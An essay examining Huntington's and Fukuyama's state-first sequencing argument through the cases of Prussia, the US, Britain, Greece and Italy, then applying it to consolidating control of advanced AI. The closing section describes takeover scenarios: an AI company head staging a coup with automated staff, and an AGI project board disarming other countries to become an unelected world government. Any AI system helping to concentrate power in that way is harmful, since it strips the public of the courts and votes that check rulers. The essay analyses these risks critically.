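# State capacity before accountability: the sequencing argument and the consolidation of AI control

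## State capacity, rule of law and accountability

Political scientists have long argued over whether the order in which a country acquires its institutions affects how it turns out. Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama are the best-known defenders of the state-first argument, which holds that countries do better if they build an effective state before they introduce democracy. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the argument would favor giving a single body control of the most powerful systems first and constraining that body later. The history of states is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether such a body could later be limited, as some states were, but the comparison quickly goes wrong if words like "strong" and "first" change meaning partway through.

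### The basic terms

Following the German sociologist Max Weber, Fukuyama defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly of legitimate force over a territory. In *State-Building*, Fukuyama (2004) says more bluntly that a state can send someone with a uniform and a gun to make you obey. For example, a driver pulls over when a police officer waves the car to the side of the road, but would probably not do so for a stranger making the same gesture.

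State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example when it taxes, enforces the law or runs services. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2014), Fukuyama described the economist Jean Drèze's study of poor states in northern India, where about half the schoolteachers were drawing pay without coming to work. A later survey, after ten years of reform and much anger in the press, found about the same share absent. Fukuyama blamed patronage (also called clientelism), the practice of giving public jobs and favours in return for political support. Politicians had given the posts to their supporters and had little reason to care about the lessons. Bureaucratic quality is the extent to which a government avoids patronage by choosing officials on merit and having them apply rules impartially.

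India is a democracy, yet the teachers still stayed away, so capacity and democracy need separate definitions. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama 2013) defines governance as the ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. If the definition of good government included democracy, nobody could test whether democracy improves government. Fukuyama acknowledges, in discussing the political scientist Bo Rothstein, that by this standard concentration camp guards who work efficiently would seem to score above guards who take bribes, so high capacity does not make a government good. Capacity is also hard to measure. Researchers often use the share of national income that a government collects in tax, but a low share can reflect choice as well as weakness. The United States, for example, collected a far larger share in both world wars than it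 does in peacetime.

Rule of law means rules that bind the most powerful people in a country as well as everyone else. A prime minister caught speeding pays the fine and cannot abolish the speed limit to avoid it. Fukuyama (2014), in *What Is Political Development?*, contrasts this with rule by law, where the ruler's commands bind the population but not the ruler. A country has rule of law only if its rulers cannot change the law to suit themselves, however evenly they enforce it. A company that can rewrite its own AI safety policy at will fails this test, even if its staff follow the current version faithfully.

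Accountability is the means, chiefly elections and parliaments, by which rulers must answer to the ruled and the ruled can remove them. It differs from the rule of law in that voters can remove a ruler who has broken no law, such as a mayor who failed to get the rubbish collected. Fukuyama accepts that an unelected ruler can serve the public well, and calls this substantive accountability, as distinct from the procedural accountability that elections provide. But he thinks people usually cannot trust an unconstrained ruler to stay responsive forever. The same concern would apply to a well-meaning controller of powerful AI.

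### Mann's two kinds of power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two senses in which a state can be strong. Despotic power is what rulers can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups", meaning the classes, firms, churches and other groups outside the state. A tyranny is strong in this sense when its ruler can jail anyone. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory, as a democracy does when it taxes every worker's wages.

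Mann illustrates despotic power with a Lewis Carroll queen who shouts "off with his head" and is obeyed. (He calls her the Red Queen, but the line belongs to the Queen of Hearts.) Her subjects were fairly safe if they stayed out of her sight, because she had trouble reaching them. A modern democratic government cannot execute people at will, but it knows what most people earn, deducts tax at source, and can enforce a decision almost anywhere in the country within a day. According to Mann, no state before about 1850 could tax income this way without the consent of the taxpayer or the taxpayer's neighbours and kin.

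Since a state can have much or little of either power, Mann arrived at four types.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Real states only approximate these types, and Mann did not think the two powers were fully independent in practice. A state that reaches further makes more binding rules, which makes it more likely to act despotically towards individuals and marginal groups, even if it is weak against powerful ones. Mann also suspected that despotic control can reduce a state's reach. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some reach this way, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

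State capacity is nearly synonymous with infrastructural power, which Fukuyama identifies as the kind of power of interest in studying governance. The careful versions of the state-first argument are arguments for infrastructural power. Much of the dispute is about whether a country can gain it without a period of despotic power.

### A tax office that answers to courts

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, clearly belongs in Mann's bureaucratic category. According to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), it raised £966.4 billion in the year, and it deals with around 40 million individuals and 5.7 million businesses, a reach few emperors came close to.

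A taxpayer who thinks HMRC has the law wrong can take it to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. According to the trade magazine Tax Journal, HMRC won 93% of its cases there in 2024–25 and just over 70% of those that went on to higher courts. Under the rule of law, it sometimes loses to people with a tiny fraction of its resources. HMRC is also accountable to Parliament, which receives its accounts. Parliament's auditor, who heads the National Audit Office, checks whether the money was spent as Parliament intended, and in the audit for 2025–26 gave that assurance only with stated exceptions. Voters can also remove the ministers who set the taxes.

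All this no doubt makes HMRC less effective in some ways, but HMRC estimates that the deterrent effect of its court victories brought in an extra £8.2 billion in 2025–26, according to Tax Journal. That estimate leaves out whatever its defeats cost. Still, a ruling from judges who might have decided the other way presumably persuades other taxpayers more than a letter from the tax office would. An institution can be both capable and constrained, and the constraint can make it more capable. We can't tell from HMRC's present condition whether the capability or the constraint came first.

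### Capacity, monopoly and freedom from limits

AI consolidation means bringing the most capable AI systems under one controller, such as a company, a government or a coalition. Writers already disagree about versions of it. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) objects to leaving so dangerous a technology in the hands of oligarchs, while *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) opposes political control of the technology. An American takeover of American companies would consolidate AI within one country but not worldwide, because it would leave out systems built elsewhere.

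Consolidation of AI control refers to who holds the systems, which is separate from how well the holder can run them and what restrains the holder. Weber's definition of the state makes these easy to confuse because it includes a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, which leads readers to picture the state as both competent and unchecked.

An organisation can have capacity, a monopoly or freedom from limits without having all three. HMRC is capable and has sole charge of national taxation, but it works under limits. Nigeria's public electricity utility, NEPA, was the official supplier, but it supplied power so badly that, as Fukuyama told the Carnegie Council, Nigerians said the initials stood for "No Electric Power Anytime", and businesses bought their own generators at several times the cost. A militia in a collapsed state may obey nobody, yet control only three streets and provide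 nothing there.

A capability can also outlast the state's monopoly on it. Mann's example is writing, which began inside the state in Mesopotamia, with temple scribes who recorded property and debts, and for a long time supported despotic rule. By around the first millennium BC, simpler alphabetic scripts had spread to traders, village priests and loose federations of small cities, and states had lost control of writing. Mann thought this was typical of such techniques, which also spread from private groups to states.

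The case for consolidating control of AI needs separate arguments that a highly competent body should be in charge of dangerous systems, that there should be only one such body, and that it must be free of courts, inspectors or voters while it establishes itself. Competence, monopoly and freedom from oversight do affect one another, however. Rivals limit a body's power because customers, staff and allies can go over to them, and a monopoly removes that limit even if every law stays in place.

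### Four readings of "the state comes first"

People who say that state capacity comes before accountability may be making a logical point, describing history, making a causal claim or giving advice. It is easy to argue for one of these and come to believe another that the argument doesn't support.

Huntington (1968) gives the classic statement of the logical point in *Political Order in Changing Societies*: "Authority has to exist before it can be limited." Huntington was writing about new states beset by coups and riots, and meant much more by it, but the logic is hard to dispute. A court has nothing to restrain if the government cannot do anything. However, the logic does not require any delay between establishing power and limiting it. People can write the limits in advance, to take effect on the same day as the power.

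Whether effective states came before limits on them is a historical question that logic cannot answer. At a meeting with development practitioners at the Carnegie Endowment, Fukuyama said that rule of law developed before the modern state in the parts of the world where Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Judaism prevailed. If he is right, the modern state did not generally come before law, but Huntington's logic still holds because somebody held authority in those places.

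Even if the state had come before elections in every well-run country, that order would not show that it caused good government. Nearly all children crawl before they read, but crawling doesn't cause reading. The causal claim is that the same country would have ended up with worse government if it had held elections earlier. Fukuyama does claim this ("Sequencing therefore matters enormously"). His explanation, as summarised in the Institute for Government's *Francis Fukuyama on the Origins of Political Order and Decay*, is that countries that reformed their administration under autocracy could insulate their officials from politics. Someone who accepted the historical order could still argue that a third factor, perhaps wealth or a long history of war, produced both the early state and the good government.

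Advice needs more support than a causal claim does, because a real cause may be too terrible to recommend or impractical to reproduce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama said that the pressure of war drove much of the building of modern states in China, Prussia and Sweden, but that nobody would want countries to fight each other for 500 years to get a modern bureaucracy. Green (2015), in *Fukuyama’s history of the State, Book 2*, quotes his view that most developing countries have no realistic option of putting the state first, and that none could imitate Prussia's century and a half of military struggle. Fukuyama, the best-known living defender of the causal claim, rejects much of the advice that others draw from it. When Thomas Carothers, a scholar of democracy promotion, attacked the advice to delay democracy as a "sequencing fallacy",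 Fukuyama replied in *Liberalism versus State-Building* (2007) that the criticism was largely correct.

The advice also varies in how much it postpones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), Carothers criticized the view that a country should have a well-functioning state and the rule of law before it attempts democracy. That view postpones only elections, whereas "consolidate first, constrain later", taken literally, postpones the rule of law as well. This is a bolder recommendation, and Huntington's sentence about authority, though true, gives it almost no support.

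## Why Huntington and Fukuyama put the state first

In 1968, Huntington shocked many readers by opening *Political Order in Changing Societies* with the claim that what matters most in a country's politics is how much government it has, and that the form of that government matters less. He grouped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together because "in all three systems the government governs". If the President, the Cabinet or the Politburo (the Soviet Communist Party's top committee) made a decision, officials would probably carry it out, which was unlikely in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

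The book followed two decades of upheaval. Since the Second World War, coups had overthrown governments in 17 of the 20 Latin American countries. The US Defense Department counted 42 prolonged insurgencies around the world in 1965, up from 28 in 1958.

Huntington blamed political disorder on societies changing faster than their political institutions. When people move to cities, learn to read and listen to the radio, they start to want things from their government and stop deferring to whoever gave the orders in the village. That can happen within a few years, but it takes much longer to build parties, courts and local councils that can deal with the new demands.

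Suppose a farmer's son moves to the capital and wants clean water for his shanty town. If there is a working political party, he can complain to its local organiser, who wants his vote; otherwise, he can join a crowd outside the ministry. The army can easily overthrow a government that can neither satisfy the crowd nor disperse it. Huntington thought one battalion, two tanks and half a dozen colonels might be enough. He called this condition praetorianism, after the guards who installed and removed Roman emperors.

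Huntington did not think elections would solve this. "The problem is not to hold elections but to create organizations", he wrote, because where parties barely exist, a vote strengthens whichever groups already have a following, and these are often disruptive or reactionary. In support, he quoted James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, who wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. The quotation is awkward for anyone who wants a long gap between the two steps, because Madison was defending a constitution that created a stronger federal government and the checks on it together.

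### Against the idea that all good things go together

Huntington argued against modernization theory, which dominated American thinking about poor countries in the 1950s. Fukuyama (2011), in *Samuel Huntington's Legacy*, describes it as the optimistic view that economic growth, social change and better political institutions all come together and reinforce one another. American officials based aid policy on a version of this view, assuming that aid would produce growth and that growth would produce stability. With the Alliance for Progress, President Kennedy's aid programme for Latin America, they added land reform, housing and welfare to the measures they expected to make a country stable.

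Huntington replied that growth and stability are separate goals, and that progress towards one may help or harm the other. In the 1950s India was among the world's poorest countries but was stable under the Congress Party, while Argentina and Venezuela were unstable despite having perhaps ten times its income per head.

He also thought Americans were badly placed to see the problem, because they had inherited working institutions from seventeenth-century England and had never needed to create a government from nothing. Asked to design one, an American would produce a bill of rights, a separation of powers and regular elections, all of which are ways to limit an existing government.

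Huntington thought that communists, by contrast, knew how to make governments, though he did not think they were any better at feeding people or creating industry. He pointed out that no communist government in a modernizing country had fallen to a military coup.

Huntington judged a government's strength mainly by whether its orders took effect and its institutions held together, and by that test the Soviet Union seemed as sound as Britain. This part of his book has aged worst. In a foreword to the 2006 edition, Fukuyama called the Soviet Union's political development something of a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it. Many of the people who ran the system had stopped believing in its right to rule, yet it looked very powerful almost until it collapsed. Fukuyama concluded that democracy can destabilise a country in the short run and make it more resilient in the long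 run, which is a large amendment to Huntington's argument.

Fukuyama thought Huntington's central argument had held up better. In the Iranian revolution of 1978, for example, rapid modernization from above drove bazaar merchants and radical students into an alliance against the government. But he noted that the world had seen much less disorder since 1968 than in the two decades before, which suggests Huntington was partly describing a temporary phase.

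### From disorder to patronage

Fukuyama came to the subject through the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq. In *Building Democracy After Conflict: "Stateness" First*, Fukuyama (2005) pointed out that anyone rebuilding a country after a war has to do both state-building, which tries to create power, and democracy promotion, which tries to limit it. He thought the tension between the two had no ideal solution. Despite the article's subtitle, he favoured a small foreign presence and an early handover to local control over a long period of unlimited rule, because outsiders who govern for too long can stop a society from developing its own institutions.

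Fukuyama then wrote a two-volume history. *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) runs from humanity's primate ancestors to the French Revolution, and *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) continues to the present. Fukuyama starts by observing that people everywhere favour their relatives and friends. Early rulers filled their governments with both and treated the country as family property. A modern state hires strangers on merit, which Fukuyama considers unnatural for human beings, hard to establish and always liable to slip. Elections seem easy by comparison. He told the Carnegie Council that we know how to stage them and that an international apparatus exists to monitor them.

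Fukuyama says that he reached the same basic conclusions as Huntington, but Huntington feared coups and riots, while Fukuyama is mostly concerned with patronage. Patronage can keep the peace, so a country can avoid the disorder Huntington feared and still have the problem that concerns Fukuyama. After Nigeria's civil war in the 1960s, its leaders shared out oil money partly to buy off groups that might otherwise have fought. In southern Italy, the Christian Democrats built a vast patronage network to keep the Communists out of power.

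### How parties come to pay their voters with jobs

Fukuyama takes his account of patronage from the political scientist Martin Shefter. Shefter (1977), in *Party and Patronage*, dealt with Germany, England and Italy, and Shefter (1993), in *Political Parties and the State*, collected later work on the United States. The usual explanation for patronage was that some peoples have a culture of it. Shefter thought culture mattered less than whether politicians could get their hands on public jobs. The argument, as Fukuyama uses it, goes like this:

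1. A country extends the vote to large numbers of poor people, and parties suddenly need hundreds of thousands of supporters.
2. Promises about national policy don't do much for a voter with little schooling and no reason to believe them. A job at the post office for his brother does.
3. The party that wins office can offer such jobs if no rule requires it to hire on merit, or if nobody powerful will defend the rule.
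4. The people it hires have every reason to campaign for it, since they may lose their posts if it loses. Their work brings in votes, and the votes secure more jobs.
5. The rival party promises its own supporters the same. A politician who gave up patronage alone would be handing an advantage to the other side, so hardly anyone in office wants reform.

The sequence stops at the third step if a merit-based civil service with influential supporters exists before the vote expands. The parties then have no jobs to hand out and must compete on policy or ideology. The supporters are essential because a new majority could repeal merit rules that nobody defended. Shefter's argument also covers parties that form outside government. The Russian and Chinese Communists had nothing to distribute before they took power, so they relied on discipline and belief, and at first they practiced much less patronage.

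Voters' poverty still matters, because it makes their support cheap. Fukuyama reports that Taiwan's ruling party paid about $10 a vote in 1993, though some 45 percent of the voters it bribed did not vote for it. In the poorer Philippines five years later, a vote cost about $3. As people grow richer, buying their votes individually becomes expensive, and ambitious people can make a better living in private business than in politics.

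Fukuyama distinguishes patronage from plain theft. A minister who sends public money to a Swiss bank gives nothing back, whereas a party boss has to deliver the job or the voter can go elsewhere. Fukuyama calls patronage an early form of democracy because it gives voters some hold over politicians, though schools and post offices suffer when the politicians' friends end up running them.

### Prussia builds the bureaucracy first

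The American Interest's *Good Government, Bad Government* (2014), an essay by Fukuyama drawn from the second volume, sets several countries side by side. The order of events in each looks roughly like this:

| Country | Mass voting | Merit-based civil service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | Late 19th century | Core in place by the early 19th century | Little patronage, but an army and bureaucracy largely beyond voters' control |
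| Britain | Late 19th century | From the 1850s | Fairly quick end to patronage |
| United States | 1830s, for white men | 1880s to 1930s | About a century of patronage, then recovery |
| Greece | 1844–1864 | Never fully established | Lasting patronage |
| Italy | After 1946, on Fukuyama's dating | Never fully established | Lasting patronage, worst in the south |

Prussia built its bureaucracy to pay for its army. In 1660 its ruler, the Great Elector, kept his troops together after a war had ended and had to reorganise the whole administration to fund them. After Napoleon crushed the Prussians in 1806, reforming ministers opened the civil service to educated middle-class men. By the time Germany was holding mass elections, officials had a strong sense of their own traditions, and conservative and upper-middle-class parties were ready to protect them. Shefter calls this alliance an "absolutist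 coalition". Parliament had no power over appointments, so party leaders had no posts to offer, and parties such as the Social Democrats recruited on ideology and policy.

The arrangement survived the fall of the emperor in 1918, and much of it survived the Nazis. Its resilience after 1945 is hard to admire, because the occupying powers purged some 53,000 civil servants and only about 1,000 of them stayed out for good.

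At first the bureaucracy's independence limited royal power. Under the weaker kings who followed Frederick the Great, officials increasingly saw themselves as servants of the state rather than the royal family. Ordinary subjects could expect more uniform treatment under the law, although no court could stop the king. That independence later kept parties from filling posts with their supporters, but it also helped officials and military officers resist control by elected governments, as they had long resisted control by the crown.

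The army was the worst case because it answered only to the emperor. In 1887–88 General Alfred von Waldersee pressed for a preventive war against Russia. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, held him off, saying preventive war was like committing suicide out of fear of death. Bismarck's successors were less able to restrain the generals, who drew up plans for a war on two fronts and in 1914 told the emperor that he had no choice but to attack France on the army's timetable. Historians still dispute the causes of the First World War, and Fukuyama gives the German army an especially large share of the blame. He believes the state's early strength helped drive Germany into the war and then undermined the Weimar Republic, the country's first real democracy.

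Prussia is the best example of the state-first sequence producing good administration, but the limits on that state came only after two world wars and a foreign occupation. Germany became a settled liberal democracy only in 1949, 289 years after the Great Elector kept his army. Anyone who cites Prussia as a precedent for "consolidate first, constrain later" has to count the delay, the wars and the occupation as well as the good administration.

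### The United States gives white men the vote first

The American colonies had English common law, with judges and property rights, well before they had democracy. Mass voting for white men came next, and a professional civil service came last. Gentlemen ran the early federal government, a group Fukuyama calls the friends of George Washington. Andrew Jackson, a general from frontier Tennessee with little formal schooling, won the presidency in 1828. He believed that the winner of an election should choose who worked for the government, and that the work didn't require much education.

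For roughly the next hundred years, American parties rewarded their supporters with public posts, from the federal government down to city halls, a practice known as the spoils system. It could be deadly as well as wasteful. Fukuyama told the Carnegie Council that the Union lost early battles in the Civil War because Abraham Lincoln had given commands to politicians he owed favours.

In 1881 a man seeking government office fatally shot President James Garfield. Embarrassed by the murder, Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, which created a Civil Service Commission and began recruitment on merit. Support for reform had already been growing for years. Industry had produced a new middle class that did not depend on the party bosses. Merchants, shippers and farmers resented the railroads' cosy relationship with politicians, while other reformers had no money at stake and acted out of disgust.

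The act only began to remove patronage from the federal government. Fukuyama notes in The American Interest that this took more than forty years, up to the New Deal of the 1930s, and that the party machines in New York and Chicago lasted until the 1960s. Opponents could fight reform in Congress, in the courts and in the states.

Britain had a much easier time. In 1854 two officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, recommended competitive examinations, and the main reforms followed within about fifteen years. Parliament could act quickly, and the reformers belonged to a small elite in which many of the important people knew one another. They also had to take jobs only from the relatives of aristocrats. No party yet depended on those jobs to win elections, because mass voting had not arrived. Britain's experience fits Shefter's account well. A parliament elected by few voters carried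 out the reform, without a Prussian sort of monarchy.

The American route was slow and wasteful, but voters could still repair the damage by exposing corrupt officials and electing reformers. Germans under the empire could vote too, but their votes gave them no control over the general staff. If both sequences lead to trouble, it matters which kind of trouble a country can fix by itself.

### Greece and Italy keep paying

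Greece shows that a country may not escape patronage. European powers helped the Greeks win independence from the Ottoman Empire and then gave them a Bavarian prince, Otto, as king. Otto's advisers tried and failed to set up a modern administration. Otto granted a constitution in 1844, and by 1864 all men could vote, earlier than in Britain. Greece had little industry, so people looked to the state for work, and politicians gave them jobs to win votes. By the 1870s Greece had about seven times as many civil servants per head as Britain.

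Democracy returned in 1974 after seven years of military dictatorship, and the two main parties took up the practice on a larger scale. The state-owned National Bank of Greece had been a respected exception, recruiting about 90 percent of its staff by examination. After the socialist party PASOK won power in 1981, the bank's payroll grew by as much as half. The new employees did not have to sit the examinations, and the share of patronage appointees rose from 10 to 40 percent. Under the American spoils system, a new government replaced its rival's appointees with its own. Greek unions had won job security for many public employees, so each new government added its appointees to those already there. By 2009 Greece had more than 700,000 public employees, five times as many as in 1970, and the country was about to run out of money.

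A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books argues that Fukuyama's account "relies on stereotypes" about Greece and Italy, and blames Greece's present-day corruption mainly on the euro, which gave the country access to German credit. The timing counts against that explanation, because the National Bank's hiring spree began in the 1980s and Greece adopted the euro only in 2001. Cheap credit probably allowed the parties to keep hiring this way for longer than they could otherwise have afforded.

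Italy is harder to fit into the argument. Fukuyama counts it with Greece because mass democracy after 1946 arrived before a strong modern bureaucracy, and the parties used public jobs to win votes. But the north and south have belonged to one country since the 1860s, with the same constitution and national elections. The political scientist Robert Putnam compared Italy's regional governments on twelve measures, such as how promptly they passed their budgets and how many day-care centres they provided. Northern regions such as Emilia-Romagna did consistently better than Sicily or Calabria. The Italian state introduced voting and bureaucracy in the same order in the north and the south, so the order cannot explain the difference.

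Fukuyama knows this, and he explains the south by its history and its lack of trust. Southern governments had been too weak to protect people or their property, so Sicilians hired private protectors, who became the Mafia. People who expect officials and neighbours to cheat them look after their own families first, avoid taxes and accept favours from politicians, which keeps the government weak. This explanation is plausible, but it has little to do with when people got the vote.

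### Other explanations for the same cases

The United States and Greece raise a similar difficulty. Both had mass voting before a merit-based civil service, and both got patronage, as Shefter would expect. The order of events may explain how patronage took hold, but it can't explain why only the United States later reformed.

Fukuyama offers several possible explanations. American and British cities grew up around factories, which created new occupations and interests, while in Greece and southern Italy whole villages moved to the city and brought their patrons with them. Many American and British reformers were driven by a strict Protestant conscience. Greeks had long seen their state as a tool of foreign powers, while Americans complained about theirs but considered it legitimate. Any of these explanations might be right, but there are at least as many of them as countries in the comparison,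 which has about five, so we can't tell which are correct. Fukuyama acknowledges that the number of cases is limited.

Putting the bureaucracy first does not get rid of political favours either. Japan built a strong, independent civil service early, and its parties never rewarded supporters with government jobs. They used public spending instead, which helped the Liberal Democratic Party stay in power for decades. Japan's electricity companies also gained enough influence over their regulators to weaken supervision, as became plain after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. In the United States, lobbying and campaign money have partly replaced post-office jobs as a way to trade political favours.

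A good bureaucracy also doesn't require wars like Prussia's. Norway, Finland and Iceland have governments about as clean as those of Sweden and Denmark, which fought far more in the early modern period. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were never militaristic as Prussia was. Some countries inherited good administration from a colonial power, and others, such as Singapore, copied foreign models. War doesn't guarantee a state either, since the peoples of Papua New Guinea fought one another for some 40,000 years without forming one.

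Shefter's mechanism supports only a narrower claim than "the state must come first". If politicians gain control of public jobs when they need mass support, they will probably trade the jobs for votes, and the practice will be hard to stop. That is a good reason to protect hiring from party politics early, but not to shield the government as a whole from courts or voters.

### Whether Fukuyama recommends the sequence

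As Fukuyama reads him, Huntington turned his diagnosis into advice. His work provided the basis for the "authoritarian transition", a strategy in which a modernising dictator first provides order, law and growth, and democracy comes later. Huntington wrote approvingly of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which had put an end to coups and regional strongmen. Fukuyama adds that this stability left Mexico less democratic and its economy less dynamic. Huntington's student Fareed Zakaria later proposed a variant that emphasises establishing liberal rule of law, more than order as such, before elections.

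Fukuyama does not follow them. In The American Interest he grants that the advice seems to come from his own cases, but calls it "not such a good guide to policy in the present". He had conceded much the same to Thomas Carothers in 2007.

Fukuyama's first reason against putting off democracy is practical. Building an excellent bureaucracy under authoritarian rule requires rulers who will build one, and hardly any have. Many poor countries have had rulers who stayed in power through repression and bribery, with as much patronage as any young democracy. Fukuyama names only Singapore and some Persian Gulf monarchies as coming close to the Prussian standard, and thinks their circumstances are too unusual for other countries to copy. He asks what a country would gain by delaying democracy if it gets a corrupt and incompetent dictatorship in the meantime.

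Legitimacy is a further problem for the state-first argument. Prussia's kings belonged to an old dynasty that many of their subjects accepted as having a right to rule. Most authoritarian governments founded since the middle of the twentieth century began with a coup or a power grab, so they lack that loyalty while they build the state. Elections can supply some legitimacy. Fukuyama told the Carnegie Council that this was why Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's leading Shia cleric, wanted an early vote after the American invasion. Nobody left in Iraq had an accepted right to govern, and rebuilding the state could not begin without an election. In a case like that, accountability helps to create authority, contrary to a strict state-first argument.

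Fukuyama also has a moral objection to putting off elections. He thinks that choosing one's rulers is good in itself, even when citizens choose badly, because it treats them as people with a say in their common life. Postponing elections for the sake of better administration takes that choice away from everyone who lives through the delay, and the better administration may never come.

So Fukuyama recommends the American route to most countries, even though it is slow. They will have to build capable states while holding elections, by forming a coalition of people harmed by patronage to defeat those who profit from it. Foreign experts can't do this political work for them.

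Fukuyama thinks a modern political order needs a capable state, the rule of law and accountability in some balance. A state with only the first is badly out of balance, however well it runs. In 2014, when the leaders of China, Russia and Hungary were presenting their own systems as an alternative to gridlocked democracies, he agreed that the democracies were governing badly but said that "unconstrained power is not the answer".

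## How the argument is applied to control of advanced AI

Some plans for controlling advanced AI resemble the state-first argument. Most of these concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass humans. Plans for AI control rarely mention Prussia and are more likely to cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

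Written out in full, the AI version of the argument has four premises:

1. Power over AI must exist before anyone can limit it.
2. Limits imposed early would stop that power from forming, or spoil it.
3. Once the power has formed, its holder will accept limits.
4. Control of AI resembles state power in the respects that matter.

The conclusion is that someone should consolidate control first and constrain it later.

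If Congress merged the leading American AI companies into one agency, it could put the agency under the courts in the same law. The sequencing argument therefore needs a reason to wait, such as a fear that lawsuits would tie up the agency while China overtook it. It also needs a reason to expect that the agency would obey the courts once it could refuse to. The history of states might provide both reasons, but only if running such an agency is enough like running a state.

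No author seems to have defended all four premises together, though someone may have. Nick Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the research group Forethought each hold part of the argument, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any of them.

### Bostrom on building control before the danger arrives

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

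Nuclear weapons could have been a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which it required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Any bright science student could then have destroyed a city. The government could not have kept the method secret for long, and confiscating all the glass would have been impractical.

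Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

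General protection would require police who could intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and a global authority that could restrain states. To show how far the policing might go, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would analyze the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

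A system like that would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore thinks that the power to control may have to exist before the danger. This order differs from the one in the state-first argument, because a government could build the system early and limit it from the start.

He suggests that governments might build such a system and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a future tyrant would only have to switch it on. To reduce the risk, designers could require several independent parties to give permission before the system worked, and could show officials only the information they needed. A careful project begun in calm times might even make totalitarianism less likely, if it prevented a cruder one begun in a panic. That is a good reason to start early, but it assumes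 that the designers include the safeguards from the start. If they leave them for later, a tyrant may be able to use the system without them.

Bostrom says that, as far as his hypothesis goes, it would suffice for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose order in an emergency, which would be a very large consolidation of power. But he does not judge whether the benefits of such power would outweigh its dangers, and AI is only one of the technologies he has in mind.

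### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in the chapter *The Project* of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, to alarm Washington. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government might not own the companies, and that their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

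Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive because he expects the project to happen whether or not anyone likes it. But he also argues for it, concluding that "The Project is the only sane one" of the available options. He thinks private companies cannot protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, from Chinese spies. Anyone who stole a copy of a superintelligence's weights would have that superintelligence too. He also thinks it quite plausible that the head of a company with such a system could overthrow the government.

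He thinks regulation might be an appropriate alternative if AI develops slowly, but fears it would fail in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Officials might then have to decide within days whether to delay a risky training run, amid intelligence reports that China was catching up. His argument is close to the claim that early limits do harm, but the limits he objects to are slow rules for private companies. He does not ask for a government project free from oversight by the courts or Congress.

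He relies on existing limits on the American government, including the constitution, the courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders. He points out that the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear weapons. On this view, the limits are already more than two centuries old, so there is no need to wait for the holder of the new power to accept them.

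The old limits might no longer work, because generals can check a president only while the president needs them. Aschenbrenner himself notes that the head of an AI company would not need employees' help to stage a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with an automated army would be in much the same position.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that it is an open question how the checks and balances would work, and complains that hardly anyone has tried to answer it. He wants allied democracies to join the project, partly as a check on its power. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the Vice President did not know about.

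*Against Aschenbrenner* faults him for neglecting the option of pausing development and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. The two technologies do differ greatly. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce and no company sells bombs to the public, whereas millions of people already use AI at work, and a model is a file that can be copied.

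### Forethought on a provisional world government

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project left everyone else far behind. If people can make AGI do what they intend, somebody has to decide whose intentions it follows, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. A large enough intelligence explosion would soon turn AGI into superintelligence. The board could then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other country, which would make it an unelected world government.

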